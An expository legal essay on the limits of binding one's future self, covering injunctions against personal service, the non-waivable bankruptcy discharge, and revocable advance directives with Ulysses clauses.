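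The injunction puts more pressure on someone who cannot wait it out. In 1936 Bette Davis left Hollywood for England to escape her contract with Warner Brothers. An English judge barred her from acting for anyone else, reasoning that she could earn a living in some other occupation and so would "not be driven, although she may be tempted", to perform the contract. She went back to Warner. "Tempted" seems to understate the pressure on a film star who had to choose between her old studio and work outside acting.

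Later judges have been more realistic. In the 1960s an English court refused to stop the Troggs, a pop group, from replacing their manager, because they could not work without a manager and so would in effect have had to keep him. The American *Restatement* also rules out an injunction that would probably force a person back into an unwanted personal relationship or leave them with no other reasonable way to make a living. In 1964 Paramount obtained an injunction against Bette Davis, but Krawiec and Oman recount that a California appeal court lifted it because its purpose was to push her into performing.

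An order not to work for a competitor does not force people back to work if they can afford not to work at all. The basketball player Rick Barry signed with Oakland for the 1967–68 season while he was under contract to the San Francisco Warriors. A court barred him from playing for Oakland, and he sat out the year. The trial court found that the Warriors would have taken in about $750,000 from ticket sales with Barry, instead of $346,000, but it awarded them no damages for the difference. The injunction had spared them the further loss they would have suffered if he had played for a nearby competitor.

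Krawiec and Oman use a simplified version of the case to show how a player can exploit this. In their version, the season is worth $500 to the team, playing it would cost the player $400, and the injunction would cost him $300. Because he would rather sit out than play, he can threaten to do so unless the team pays him extra for a season he has already agreed to play. The team will pay up to $500 rather than lose him. The threat would not work if a court could order him to play.

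### Fears of slavery

The best-known English statement of the moral case for the rule comes from *De Francesco v. Barnum* (1890). A girl of fourteen had bound herself for seven years to De Francesco, who taught stage dancing. She could not marry or perform professionally without his consent. He did not have to find her work or support her when she had none, and he could end the arrangement without her agreement. When she took a job with Barnum, De Francesco sued.

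Lord Justice Fry refused to enforce such harsh terms against a child. He was also unwilling to make adults continue a personal relationship they no longer wanted, and he thought judges should take care not to "turn contracts of service into contracts of slavery".

The girl's age and her one-sided contract were enough to decide the case, so it gives little guidance on an adult like Wagner, who had a short, well-paid engagement. Krawiec and Oman think it obtuse to compare a wealthy executive or entertainer bound by a limited contract with someone born into slavery.

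In the United States the same worry arises under the Thirteenth Amendment. In his earlier article on the amendment, Oman argued that "involuntary servitude" had a fairly settled legal meaning by 1865. Northern courts had worked it out in cases where slaveholders brought people into free states and tried to keep them there by contract. Judges looked for coercion in signing, a long term, extensive power of the master over the servant, and inadequate pay. The Supreme Court, he argued, has found involuntary servitude only where at least one of these features was present, and arguably all four. An order to finish a short, freely chosen and well-paid job would have none of them.

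This is a good argument against treating the Amendment as an automatic bar, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. But *Bailey v. Alabama* poses a difficulty for the argument. The majority objected to the compulsion itself, whatever the worker had agreed to, and a court order also relies on compulsion, since a person who defies it can face fines or jail for contempt.

Even if Oman is right, the effect may be small. Telman (2025), in *When Specific Performance of Personal Service Contracts Is the Right Remedy*, notes that no court has refused an order solely because of the Amendment. Judges also cite the difficulty of supervising the work and the friction between the parties, and those reasons would still apply.

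### The proposal to allow some orders

Krawiec and Oman would let courts order personal service in a narrow set of cases. Both sides must have agreed to the remedy in writing and have roughly equal bargaining power, which a court could infer if the worker had a lawyer or an agent. Money must be an inadequate remedy, either because nobody can calculate the loss or because there is no good substitute for the worker. Even if these conditions were met, the judge could refuse to issue the order. An order could last no more than a year, a limit Krawiec and Oman borrow from Ohio's 1802 constitution, which capped certain indentures at that length.

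Most American workers would not meet these conditions because they work at will. They can quit at any time without breaking a promise, so a court has nothing to enforce. Fixed-term contracts mostly go to people such as chief executives, athletes and entertainers.

One argument for the proposal is that an order would rarely lead to forced work, because the parties would bargain over it. The coach with the offer worth 500,000 dollars more would have to buy his release, and the university would accept no less than the 300,000 it stood to lose. They would settle on a price between the two figures, and no judge would need to estimate the loss. If his offer were worth only 150,000 more, the release would cost him more than he would gain by leaving, so he would stay.

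The other main argument is that an employer who cannot count on a worker staying has less reason to train her or build a project around her. Krawiec and Oman give the example of Jennifer Lawrence. Many actresses might have played the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, but after the first film Lionsgate could not replace her without ruining the sequels. An injunction might have kept her out of a competing film, but it would not have made her act in Lionsgate's next one.

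They also point to the armed forces, which can punish desertion and often pay for long and expensive professional training. This is some evidence that employers invest more in training when they can punish people for leaving, but armies also train people because no civilian school teaches much of what soldiers need to know. The example doesn't show how much more a hospital or a film studio would spend on training if it could punish people for quitting.

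The conditions also limit how much the proposal could help people with nothing to pledge. A worker like Bailey, whose future labour was almost all he had to offer, would not qualify. Krawiec and Oman accept that this is paternalistic and that some ordinary workers might want to trade the right to leave for a secure job. They prefer to begin with people who can look after themselves, but such people can usually already back their promises with money and reputation.

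### The coach, the schoolteacher and the pop star

Gerry DiNardo signed a five-year contract to coach at Vanderbilt University in 1990, at a base salary of 100,000 dollars. After four years he left for Louisiana State University, where he reportedly later earned 585,000 dollars. Vanderbilt sued under a clause that fixed the damages in advance, and they settled for an undisclosed amount. Krawiec and Oman see this as the ideal case for a court order enforcing the contract, because DiNardo's brother, a lawyer, represented him, nobody could say how much his departure would reduce ticket sales, donations and recruiting, and the settlement shows that the parties were able to bargain.

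Telman agrees that courts should drop the absolute rule, but he doubts that a university or a coach would agree to such an order. A reluctant coach would struggle to motivate his players, and recruits would stay away. Universities also seem to care more about winning than about keeping a coach. In 2023 Texas A&M agreed to pay its football coach, Jimbo Fisher, 75 million dollars to leave. Coaches and universities negotiate in detail what each side pays if the contract ends early, and Telman thinks they would rather fix that amount beforehand than bargain over it after a lawsuit. He seems right about many of them, but existing contracts can't show whether others would accept such an order, because lawyers have little reason to draft a clause that no court will enforce.

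The proposal would not normally apply to a schoolteacher, for example. Many American teachers have one-year contracts, because a mid-year departure disrupts a school. But the school can usually find a replacement and estimate the cost, and many contracts already set the sum a teacher owes for leaving early. Few teachers have their own lawyer when they negotiate. Krawiec and Oman think a union is no substitute for one, because its duty is to its members as a group.

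The pop star is an intermediate case, because the loss from a cancelled concert may be easy to calculate while the loss from a cancelled tour may not. When Michael Jackson died in 2009, the promoter AEG had spent more than 20 million dollars on his fifty London shows and had managed to insure fewer than half of them. No court order could have helped AEG, but the case shows how much a promoter can lose if a star backs out.

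Telman's own test is whether an order would lead the parties to settle or, if they don't, whether one side would work willingly and the other wouldn't obstruct. He thinks an order against Dempsey might pass, since a champion who had to fight would fight to win. He is less sure about pop stars, and cites Madonna, whose lawyers answered a complaint about a late start by arguing that no fan of hers would expect her on stage at the advertised time.

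His test also covers cases where the worker wants to work and the other side refuses. His example is a pianist who takes a job at a fashionable bar hoping to be noticed by wealthy patrons. If the owner backs out, the fee is poor compensation for losing that chance, and a court order would let the pianist play. Dagan and Heller would also make it easier to get orders against employers who break a promise of continued employment.

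### The freedom to change one's mind

Dagan and Heller defend the ban on ordering people to work, and would not let parties contract out of it. They think contract law exists to help people plan their lives, partly by letting them make promises that others will rely on. But people also need to be able to revise their plans. A contract gives a person's present self power over her future self, so in their view the law should enforce it only as far as planning requires.

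Dagan and Heller think damages and orders to perform a contract limit the future self in fundamentally different ways. A person who owes damages has less money but can still decide what to do with her days. Under an order, the court decides what she does, and in a service contract it makes her cooperate personally in someone else's project. Dagan and Heller would let people agree to such orders in many other kinds of contract, but not in service contracts.

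Krawiec and Oman reply that damages are often a heavier burden than an order to perform. A musician who cancels one lucrative concert may owe a ruinous sum, whereas an order would have taken up a single evening. Damages can also involve compulsion, since a court may hold a debtor in contempt for hiding assets from it. A person under an order can still change her mind if she pays the other party to release her.

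The concert is a good example for Krawiec and Oman because it is so short. A year of working for someone she has come to dislike is much closer to what Dagan and Heller have in mind. The right to buy a release also depends on having money. A coach with a rich new employer can probably pay, but someone who wants to leave because she is ill or miserable may have no new salary. Dagan and Heller's argument is therefore strongest for people with modest means, whom Krawiec and Oman would exclude anyway. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the law should let a wealthy performer knowingly give up the right to walk away.

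### Supervising unwilling work

The practical objection is that a court can order a coach to turn up but can hardly tell whether he is trying. Krawiec and Oman answer that judges already assess the quality of work whenever they decide whether someone has performed a contract properly. American courts have supervised whole prison systems and school districts for years. A judge could appoint a panel of retired coaches at the parties' expense, or use statistics as a first sign of shirking. Coaches and performers also work in public and have reputations to protect.

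Statistics seem the weakest of these tools. Telman notes that DiNardo won 19 games and lost 25 at Vanderbilt, had three good seasons and two losing ones at Louisiana State, and then won 8 and lost 27 at Indiana. Nobody could tell from those records when he was trying hardest. Robert Hillman, reviewing the proposal for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, also doubted that reputation would be enough, because good performances need enthusiasm. Krawiec and Oman argue that people can work together after a dispute, citing court orders that make employers take back wrongly dismissed workers, but Hillman wanted to know how those reinstatements had turned out.

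A Maine case shows what can happen when a court expects people to settle and they don't, though it concerned a house rather than a job. Sarah Hodgkin promised her house to her daughter and son-in-law, the Brackenburys, if they moved from Missouri and cared for her until she died. They came in 1915, and the family soon quarrelled. In 1917 the state's highest court upheld the Brackenburys' right to the house, which left all three living there together. Telman reports that the son-in-law read the judgment aloud to Hodgkin for amusement, and that when she asked for food at the table, someone threw it at her. The family was in and out of court until she died in 1921.

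### What employers use instead

Employers who cannot hold workers to a promise to stay have found other ways to discourage them from leaving. A non-compete clause bars a worker from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. Like the injunction against Wagner, it makes leaving less rewarding, but it can also bind at-will workers who never promised to stay. The sandwich chain Jimmy John's made its workers agree not to work for competitors for two years after leaving, until New York's attorney general ended the practice in 2016.

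In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a rule that would have banned nearly all non-competes nationwide. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. State law therefore governs most of these clauses. California voids almost all of them, and Minnesota has banned new ones since 2023, but many states enforce them if their length and scope are reasonable.

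Clawbacks and training repayment terms require workers to pay if they leave early. A clawback makes them return money they have already received, such as a signing bonus. A training repayment term treats the cost of a course as a debt that shrinks while the worker stays. If the employer values a course at 12,000 dollars and forgives 500 a month, a worker who leaves after six months owes 9,000. This may be a fair way to share the cost of a useful qualification. But if the course was worth much less than the employer claims, the debt mainly serves to keep the worker from quitting.

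A California law, AB 692, bans most terms that make workers pay if they leave, in contracts made on or after 1 January 2026. It allows repayment of tuition for a transferable qualification, subject to conditions, and exempts approved apprenticeships. An employer may also reclaim part of a signing bonus from someone who resigns within two years, if the amount shrinks over time and the worker could have chosen to receive the bonus at the end instead. An employer who breaks the law owes each affected worker their actual losses or 5,000 dollars, whichever is more.

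Krawiec and Oman argue that a firm promise to work for a fixed term would often be better for both sides than non-competes and complicated bonus rules. That may well be true for an executive, but their proposal would not give the sandwich maker this alternative, since no court would order her to stay.

Employers can also pay people after they have stayed. Some universities give coaches a large bonus for completing a contract, which requires no court order and leaves no debt to collect if the coach quits early. But the worker has to trust the employer to pay, and has to manage without the money until then.

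## Bankruptcy discharge and why it cannot be signed away

Most people who have relied on a broken promise can sue for money, including an employer who cannot make a worker stay. Bankruptcy law limits this remedy too. Someone who cannot pay her debts can have most of them discharged, even if she agreed when she borrowed not to seek a discharge.

### A Chapter 7 case in numbers

Most Americans who file for bankruptcy use Chapter 7 or Chapter 13 of the federal Bankruptcy Code. In Chapter 7, debtors give up some of their property and keep what they earn afterwards. In Chapter 13, they keep their property and repay at least part of their debts from their earnings.

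Suppose the cabinetmaker has taken the shopkeeper's money, abandoned the job and run out of cash. She owns 20,000 dollars' worth of property, including 8,000 dollars' worth of tools and household goods that are exempt, meaning that ordinary creditors cannot take them. She owes 60,000 dollars to the shopkeeper, her suppliers and credit-card companies, and another 20,000 on a federal student loan. She also has a van worth 10,000 dollars and still owes that amount on the loan she bought it with. The lender can repossess the van if she stops paying.

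Once the cabinetmaker files for bankruptcy, her creditors must stop trying to collect. As the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Montana explains, a trustee then sells whatever is not exempt and pays creditors from the proceeds. Her trustee sells 12,000 dollars' worth of property. If his fee and the costs of the sale come to 2,000, he has 10,000 to share among creditors owed 80,000, or 12.5 cents for each dollar of debt. The student lender, owed 20,000, receives 2,500, and the shopkeeper and the others, owed 60,000 in total, share 7,500. The trustee does not sell the van, because the proceeds would go only to the van lender.

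According to the U.S. Courts' *Discharge in Bankruptcy*, the discharge usually comes about four months after the debtor files. It permanently bars creditors from trying to collect the debts it covers, so the cabinetmaker no longer owes the remaining 52,500 dollars to the shopkeeper and the others. She still owes 17,500 dollars on the student loan, because student loans normally survive bankruptcy. She no longer has a personal duty to pay for the van, but the lender can take it back if she doesn't pay.

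With few exceptions, the trustee can sell only what she owned on the day she filed. If she starts a job the following week at 4,000 dollars a month, the creditors whose debts she has discharged cannot collect from her pay. She could have repaid them in full, without interest, in under five years by paying 1,000 dollars a month.

Few real cases pay creditors even as much as hers. Upsolve's *What is Chapter 7 bankruptcy?* says that more than 95 per cent pay them nothing. Hallinan (1986), in *The "Fresh Start" Policy in Consumer Bankruptcy*, cited a government estimate of 97 per cent for consumer cases a few years after the present Code took effect. If most bankrupts have no property worth selling, their lenders were probably relying on their wages, which a borrower cannot firmly pledge.

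Debtors can lose the right to a discharge by hiding property, destroying records or lying to the court. Someone who has received a Chapter 7 discharge cannot get another in a case filed within eight years of filing the first case. Companies do not get a Chapter 7 discharge. A failed company stops trading, and its unpaid debts stay with a company that has no assets.

### Why creditors cannot force Chapter 13

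Under Chapter 13, the cabinetmaker would keep her property and pay creditors for three to five years under a court-approved plan. She would normally get her discharge only after the last payment. People may choose Chapter 13 to save a house from foreclosure, or because it discharges some debts that Chapter 7 does not. *Discharge Discrimination* cites research on Cook County, Illinois, where many people filed under Chapter 13 because they owed civil debts to the government, mostly parking tickets.

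Creditors can put some debtors into Chapter 7 against their will, but only the debtor can start a Chapter 13 case. Lenders have wanted to change this since at least the 1960s, because a Chapter 13 plan gives them a share of future wages. A federal commission rejected compulsory plans in 1973. *Limited, Conditional, and Suspended Discharges in Anglo-American Bankruptcy Proceedings* (Boshkoff, 1982) says its reasons were mainly practical. When Congress was preparing the present Bankruptcy Code, a House committee noted the suggestion that a compulsory plan would violate the Thirteenth Amendment by forcing people to work for their creditors, though it acknowledged that no court had tested the point.

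The comparison with forced labour is not exact. Creditors can already take part of a debtor's pay through a court order to the employer, and the debtor remains free to quit. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Clyatt*, a debtor who may quit at any time is not a peon. But a plan works only if the debtor keeps earning for years. If she stopped working, a court could jail her for defying the plan, which would look much like the threat the Court condemned in *Bailey*. If the court did nothing, creditors would have gained little from forcing her into the plan. Even people who choose a plan often fail to finish it. Hallinan cites figures given to Congress in 1981 in which debtors had completed only about 30 per cent of such plans.

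Congress made Chapter 7 harder to enter in 2005 by requiring people whose debts are mostly personal to pass a means test. According to Nolo, the test doubles a person's income over the previous six months and compares the result with the state median for a family of that size. Anyone above the median must show that they cannot afford to repay. Those who fail can choose Chapter 13 or stay out of bankruptcy, so the test puts pressure on them without forcing them into a repayment plan. Chapter 11, a more expensive procedure used mainly by businesses, may leave a gap in this protection. Creditors can start a Chapter 11 case against an individual, and since 2005 the individual's later earnings have counted among the assets.

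### From a creditors' remedy to *Local Loan v. Hunt*

Discharge began as a way to help creditors find a merchant's assets. Parliament introduced it in the session of 1705–06 with "An Act to Prevent Frauds Frequently Committed by Bankrupts". At the time only creditors could start a bankruptcy, and only against people in trade. Baird (2006), in *Discharge, Waiver, and the Behavioral Undercurrents of Debtor-Creditor Law*, describes the Act as a carrot and a stick: a merchant who disclosed everything could be freed from his debts, while one who did not faced the death penalty. Discharge cost creditors little, because once they were satisfied that he had nothing left, the debts were almost worthless anyway.

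The first version of the law gave an honest bankrupt his discharge even if his creditors objected. Boshkoff notes that only a year later, Parliament required the consent of four-fifths of the creditors, by number and by value. Creditors could then punish a man they disliked by refusing to sign. *Historical Thoughts On Why Discharge Is Non-Waivable* cites figures later given to Parliament which suggest that only about 60 per cent of bankrupts were getting a discharge as late as 1805.

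Blackstone, writing in the 1760s, still thought that only merchants deserved this relief. He reasoned that trade required credit and that an honest trader could lose his ship in a storm. A gentleman living on rents had no such excuse, so if he borrowed more than he could repay, he had brought prison on himself. In the United States, relief for other debtors grew partly out of the campaign against imprisonment for debt. Hallinan describes how states first released debtors from jail if they handed over their property, and some then released them from the debts as well. Congress passed three short-lived bankruptcy acts before the permanent one of 1898. The 1867 act denied a discharge to anyone whose property paid less than half of what they owed, unless a majority of the creditors agreed.

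The case that did most to protect wages earned after bankruptcy from earlier creditors arose from a 300-dollar loan in Chicago. On 17 September 1930, a wage earner named Hunt borrowed the money from the Local Loan Company and assigned the company part of his future wages as security. He filed for bankruptcy the following March and received his discharge on 10 October 1932. Eight days later, the company sued his employer for a share of the wages he had earned since the bankruptcy began. Illinois's highest court had already ruled in other cases that such an assignment survived a discharge, so Hunt returned to the federal bankruptcy court and asked it to stop the lawsuit.

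In *Local Loan Co. v. Hunt* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the borrower, Hunt. Justice Sutherland reasoned that earning power is not property until it has produced earnings. The discharge had therefore ended the debt before the wages meant to secure it existed, so the company had no claim to them.

Sutherland also reasoned more broadly that a person's power to earn a living was at least as much a personal liberty as a property right, and that for a worker there was "little difference between not earning at all and earning wholly for a creditor". Hunt's loan was small, but the same rule would have to apply to someone who had assigned most of a large income for many years. Sutherland relied on the purposes of the Bankruptcy Act, not on the Thirteenth Amendment, and nobody had threatened Hunt with jail. As in peonage, though, the creditor had a claim on work that the debtor had yet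 to do.

### Clauses that waive the discharge

Some lenders were more direct and had borrowers promise never to use a discharge against them. In 1925, the Massachusetts high court refused to enforce such a promise. In *In re Weitzen* (1933), a federal court in New York explained that if these promises were enforceable, lenders could defeat the bankruptcy law by adding one sentence to their contracts. A lender would have good reason to add it, because the lender could then pursue the borrower's later wages, which other creditors could not reach.

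Later judges usually cite *Fallick v. Kehr* (1966), in which a federal appeals court said that an advance agreement to waive the benefits of bankruptcy would be void. The rule applies even if the clause was in plain view and the borrower understood it. Kelch and Slattery, in *The Mythology of Waivers of Bankruptcy Privileges*, describe a debtor named Madison who, during his fourth Chapter 13 case, agreed with a creditor that if he filed a fifth and the court dismissed it, he would not file a sixth. The fifth was dismissed and he filed a sixth anyway. The court held that even a bargained-for and knowing waiver was void. In *In re Wank* (2014), a bankruptcy appeals panel in California applied the same principle to a debtor's pre-filing agreement that a particular debt would survive bankruptcy. The creditor in such a case must prove that the debt is of a kind that survives, for example because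 it arose from fraud.

### What a borrower can still promise

A borrower can make a more reliable promise by pledging property. The discharge frees her from the debt, but the lender can still take the collateral, so a mortgage or car loan is worth more to a lender than an unsecured promise. She can even pledge some exempt property that ordinary creditors cannot take. Baird observes that a family heirloom makes excellent security because it is worth far more to the borrower than its sale price.

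The law does make this hard to do casually. Under current American rules, a borrower who wants to use her wedding ring as collateral generally has to take it to a pawnbroker and leave it there. A lender can take a claim on furniture that stays in her home only if the loan paid for that furniture. Baird traces the concern to *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). Williams owed a store about $1,300 for household goods and had paid all but $164 of it when she bought a $514 stereo. Fine print in the contract made everything she had bought there over the years security for the new debt.

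After filing, she may also revive a debt by signing a reaffirmation agreement. If the cabinetmaker needs to keep her van, the lender may insist that she take on the 10,000-dollar debt again. If she later defaults and the van sells for 6,000, she will owe the other 4,000. Without the agreement, she would lose only the van. Her lawyer must therefore certify that she understands the agreement and that it will not cause her undue hardship, and she has at least sixty days to change her mind. If she has no lawyer, a judge must first explain the consequences to her.

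A debtor can give up the whole discharge too, but only after the case has begun. *Waiver of Discharge* notes that earlier law required only that the bankrupt file a written waiver, and that the present Code also requires the court to approve it. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Indiana holds a hearing to check that the debtor understands what she is giving up and is acting freely. Debtors rarely want to do this. One who did, in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Utah, represented herself and combined her waiver with a request to dismiss two related proceedings. By the time a debtor waives the discharge this way, her lenders have already decided whether to lend to her, so the waiver cannot help her get a loan.

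Some promises survive bankruptcy because of what was promised. After the actress Tia Carrere signed a long-term contract with ABC for the soap opera *General Hospital*, another network offered her a regular part in *The A-Team*. She filed for bankruptcy to escape her promise not to appear elsewhere, but the court would not let her use bankruptcy for this. Baird points out that courts disagree about such promises. Like Hunt's assignment, an order to stay off other networks gives someone else control over a person's future income, although the order is not a debt.

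### Debts that survive

The U.S. Courts count 19 kinds of debt that Chapter 7 does not discharge, while *Discharge Discrimination* counts 21. They include child support and alimony, most taxes from recent years, fines owed to the government, and damages for injuring someone while driving drunk. Debts from fraud or from deliberate and malicious injury also survive, but usually only if the creditor asks the court to rule on them and proves the misconduct. Some of these exceptions protect creditors who never chose to lend, such as children or accident victims, and others keep people from escaping the consequences of their own wrongdoing.

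*Discharge Discrimination* argues that the exceptions to discharge are inconsistent. Tennessee police officers beat Gerald Bruner, leaving him with permanent brain damage, and he won $100,000 in damages. When the officers filed for bankruptcy, they could discharge the award unless he proved that they had acted wilfully and maliciously. If a court had fined Bruner for running away from them, he could not have discharged the fine.

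Student loans are different because the debtor has done nothing wrong and the lender chose to lend. Congress first restricted their discharge in 1976. Boshkoff recounts that the misdeeds of one couple in Arkansas came up often in the hearings beforehand. The House Judiciary Committee wanted to drop the restriction from the new Bankruptcy Code, but the full House put it back. At first borrowers could discharge the loans once they had been due for five years, but Congress later removed that option.

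Borrowers can now discharge most student loans only if they prove that repayment would cause "undue hardship" to them and their dependants. Most courts use a three-part test from *Brunner*, a 1987 New York case. The borrower must show that she cannot maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that her situation is likely to persist, and that she has made a good-faith effort to repay. These loans let an eighteen-year-old with no property make the kind of pledge that could not be enforced against Hunt. But the borrower cannot choose to pay more for a student loan that keeps the ordinary right of discharge.

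Baird partly defends the rule. Education raises later earnings, so it seems fair that those earnings should pay for it, much as a borrower must pay for a stereo if she wants to keep it. Leaving home for college is also a more considered decision than using a credit card. He admits that the second point fails for many shorter courses, which students can start without moving or giving up a job. And when education does not raise earnings, the borrower still owes the debt but lacks the income that was supposed to repay it.

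### Why not let borrowers choose?

The best-known defence of the ban on waivers is Thomas Jackson's article *The Fresh-Start Policy in Bankruptcy Law* (1985). Jackson accepted that people with perfect self-control and foresight could decide for themselves whether the right to a discharge was worth what lenders charged for it. But he thought people often give in to the impulse to spend now, even when they would prefer on reflection to save, and underestimate the risk that borrowing poses to their later well-being. The same weaknesses that lead someone to borrow too much will lead them to sign away the discharge, and someone who recognises these weaknesses in themselves may want a law that removes the temptation.

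Baird explains that people may misjudge the risk because they see that any particular misfortune is unlikely but overlook how likely it is that at least one will occur. If illness, divorce and job loss each have an independent one-in-ten chance of happening during the life of a loan, the chance of at least one is about 27 per cent.

Jackson's remaining argument is that a waiver can harm people other than the debtor. A debtor whose wages all go to creditors may be unable to support her family and may need public assistance. She also has less reason to work, because creditors can take extra pay but not free time. A borrower who considers only her own interests will ignore much of this when she signs a waiver. Jackson thought the discharge also gave lenders a reason to watch for customers who borrow too much, since lenders bear part of the loss.

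The arguments about misjudgment explain why a waiver in the small print of a credit-card agreement should fail, but they do not clearly rule out one that a borrower signs after a lawyer has explained it. Baird answers that nobody has found a formality that would make people stop and think in the settings where most borrowing happens. The argument about harm to others is broader, since a careful borrower's children may suffer as much as a careless one's. But it also counts against letting student loans survive bankruptcy, so it does not explain the law as it stands.

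A second theory treats the discharge as insurance. Suppose a lender makes a hundred one-year loans of 1,000 dollars and needs 105,000 back. If everyone repays, each owes 1,050. If four borrowers receive a discharge and pay nothing, the other 96 must each repay about 1,094. The extra 44 dollars is in effect a premium, and the discharge is the payout a borrower receives in bankruptcy.

People can usually decline insurance, so Baird thinks borrowers should be able to waive the discharge if insurance were its only purpose. Hallinan calls it a compulsory allocation of risk, which he thinks rests on assumptions about how competently consumers borrow and what their defaults cost society. Another possible reason for compulsion is that a discharge people could waive might disappear even though many valued it. If the safest borrowers waived it to save the 44 dollars, those who kept it would be riskier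 on average and the premium would rise. More people would then waive it, until asking to keep it looked like admitting that one expected to fail.

*Historical Thoughts On Why Discharge Is Non-Waivable* offers a much simpler explanation for the ban: it survived out of habit after its original purpose had faded. Its author studied the records and pamphlets surrounding the first English statute and found no sign that anyone had asked whether a debtor could waive the discharge. The question would have made little sense, because the discharge existed to help creditors, who also decided whether a merchant went bankrupt. This may well be right about the eighteenth century, but judges in 1925 and 1933 considered the question and gave reasons for their answer. The rule's origins also do not settle whether it is a good rule now, as the historian accepts.

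Kelch and Slattery would enforce advance waivers of bankruptcy protection that the parties had truly bargained over, and let ordinary contract law strike down the unfair ones. They point out that people can waive the right to remain silent or to have a jury trial, which protect far more than money. Nobody has a constitutional right to bankruptcy, since the Constitution allows Congress to pass a bankruptcy law but does not require one. They also argue that the text of the Code does not forbid advance waivers, and that judges are only guessing when they predict that lenders would put one in every contract. In their view, the courts' hostility to waivers is left over from the Great Depression.

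Their comparison with criminal trials supports their argument less than it seems to. A defendant waives a jury after the state has charged her, usually in front of a judge, and not on a form signed years earlier. Similarly, a debtor may waive the discharge after filing. Their reading of the Code is also hard to accept, because the Code sets detailed conditions for waivers and reaffirmations after filing, and these would be nearly pointless if a clause in the original loan had the same effect. The Massachusetts ruling also came four years before the Depression began.

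Kelch and Slattery's argument is stronger for companies. Many of the cases they discuss concern businesses that had agreed to let a lender seize collateral without delay if they went bankrupt, and some courts have given such agreements weight. A company has no family to support and no working life to protect, so much of Jackson's argument does not apply to it. For individuals, they concede that courts might refuse to enforce most waivers in consumer contracts. In that case, someone who has only wages to pledge would be in much the same position as now.

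### England and the European Union

English courts long had more discretion than American ones. When Boshkoff compared the two systems in 1982, an English judge could make a discharge conditional on further payments, or delay it to show disapproval of the debtor's conduct. In England and Wales today, a bankrupt is normally discharged automatically after one year. But a court can order her to hand over part of her income for up to three years, as long as it leaves her enough for her family's reasonable needs. Unlike creditors in Chapter 7, English creditors therefore have some claim on a bankrupt's later wages, although the order cannot make her keep her job.

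Boshkoff also found that France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had no comparable discharge. The European Union's restructuring directive of 2019 requires member states to give honest, insolvent entrepreneurs a way to obtain a full discharge within three years. States may make this depend on partial repayment, as long as the amount reflects the entrepreneur's income and assets. They may also exclude some debts or make dishonest debtors wait longer. The directive encourages but does not require them to treat consumers the same way.

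## Advance directives and the power to revoke them

The law on advance directives lets patients revoke instructions they gave for their own benefit, usually with very little formality. This suits most patients, but it is a problem for those who know that illness will make them refuse treatment they now want.

### Making and revoking a directive

A directive can give instructions, such as refusing a ventilator, appoint a proxy to make decisions, or do both. Under the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)*, a model law that American states may adopt, a patient can give an instruction in any form, even by telling a nurse, who must then record it. To appoint a proxy, she needs a signed record and one witness, who may attend by video.

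The proxy normally cannot decide for the patient until a court or a qualified professional finds that the patient lacks capacity, which is roughly the ability to understand a decision and its main consequences and to communicate it. If the patient objects to a professional's finding, it usually counts only if a second professional confirms it or a court agrees, unless she needs prompt treatment to avoid death or serious harm.

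Revoking a directive is easy too, because anything the patient does that clearly shows she wants to revoke it is enough, including a remark to a nurse. A new instruction also overrides an older one that conflicts with it. She loses this power only once a court or a professional finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke. If she objects to a professional's finding, a second professional must agree with it. The test is whether she has the capacity to make the particular decision. The Uniform Law Commission gives the example of a patient who cannot follow a complex medical choice but knows that she has fallen out with her sister and no longer wants her as proxy.

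Some laws let patients revoke an advance directive even if they lack capacity. The commission's 1989 model law let terminally ill patients revoke a refusal of life support whatever their mental condition. That was a cautious rule, since a confused patient who revoked would at least stay alive. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets people withdraw an advance refusal of treatment, even orally, as long as they have capacity. But the refusal also stops being valid if the patient has done something clearly inconsistent with it.

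### A patient who expected to refuse

*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) follows a patient in south-east London whom it calls Jessica. She is in her fifties and has had bipolar disorder for decades. The condition causes episodes of mania, in which people may be sleepless, reckless and sometimes psychotic, and episodes of depression, but many people are well in between. Jessica had been in hospital four times, once compulsorily. Mania had damaged her career, and she had just received a job offer. If she became manic again, she wanted to get into hospital quickly, but she knew she might refuse to go.

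While she was well, she wrote a crisis plan with a facilitator and her psychiatrist. She listed the signs that she was becoming manic, such as spending a lot of money and inviting random people into her life, and wrote that she needed to be in hospital if she became "psychotically manic". She named the drugs she was most likely to accept. She warned against olanzapine because it made her gain weight and she tended to stop taking it when she was ill. She also refused electroconvulsive therapy. When the researchers asked what staff should do if she later contradicted the plan, she said staff should follow it.

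She relapsed the next year. At first she agreed with the plan and worked with staff on her care. As the mania grew, she told them to disregard it, saying she had been depressed when she made it. This was partly true. Her psychiatrist had postponed a drafting meeting because of her low mood, but she had finished the plan only after recovering. Doctors detained her under the Mental Health Act. Almost a year later, when she was well again, she stood by what she had written and wanted to keep the self-binding part.

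Suppose Jessica had lived in an American state with the ordinary rule on revocation. If she had told the first nurse she met to ignore the plan, and nobody had yet found that she lacked capacity, she would have revoked it. The psychiatrist who saw her the next day would have had no plan to follow, although Jessica had written one for exactly that situation.

Requiring patients to have capacity before they can revoke a directive helps, but the outcome then depends on an assessment made in a crisis, of a patient who may argue well. Jessica's doctors were able to make that assessment partly because her plan included her psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity when she made it, and a note in her own words that her depression had lifted.

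Jessica's case is a clear illustration but limited evidence. The researchers chose it from their own project, partly because she was keen to publish her story. Her plan was also not legally binding, since English law does not support self-binding. The doctors had to meet the usual conditions for detaining her, and they might have met them without the plan.

### Laws that let patients bind themselves

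The 2023 model act includes a Ulysses clause that each state can adopt or leave out. Where a state adopts it, a patient can say in a directive about mental health care that she may not revoke all or part of it during a psychiatric or psychological event she specifies. She can define the event as broadly as "an acute mental health crisis" or as narrowly as one symptom combined with the refusal of one drug. She must put the directive in a separate document and sign it with two adult witnesses physically present. They must attest that, as far as they know, she understands the risks and is acting voluntarily. Neither her proxy nor her proxy's spouse can be a witness.

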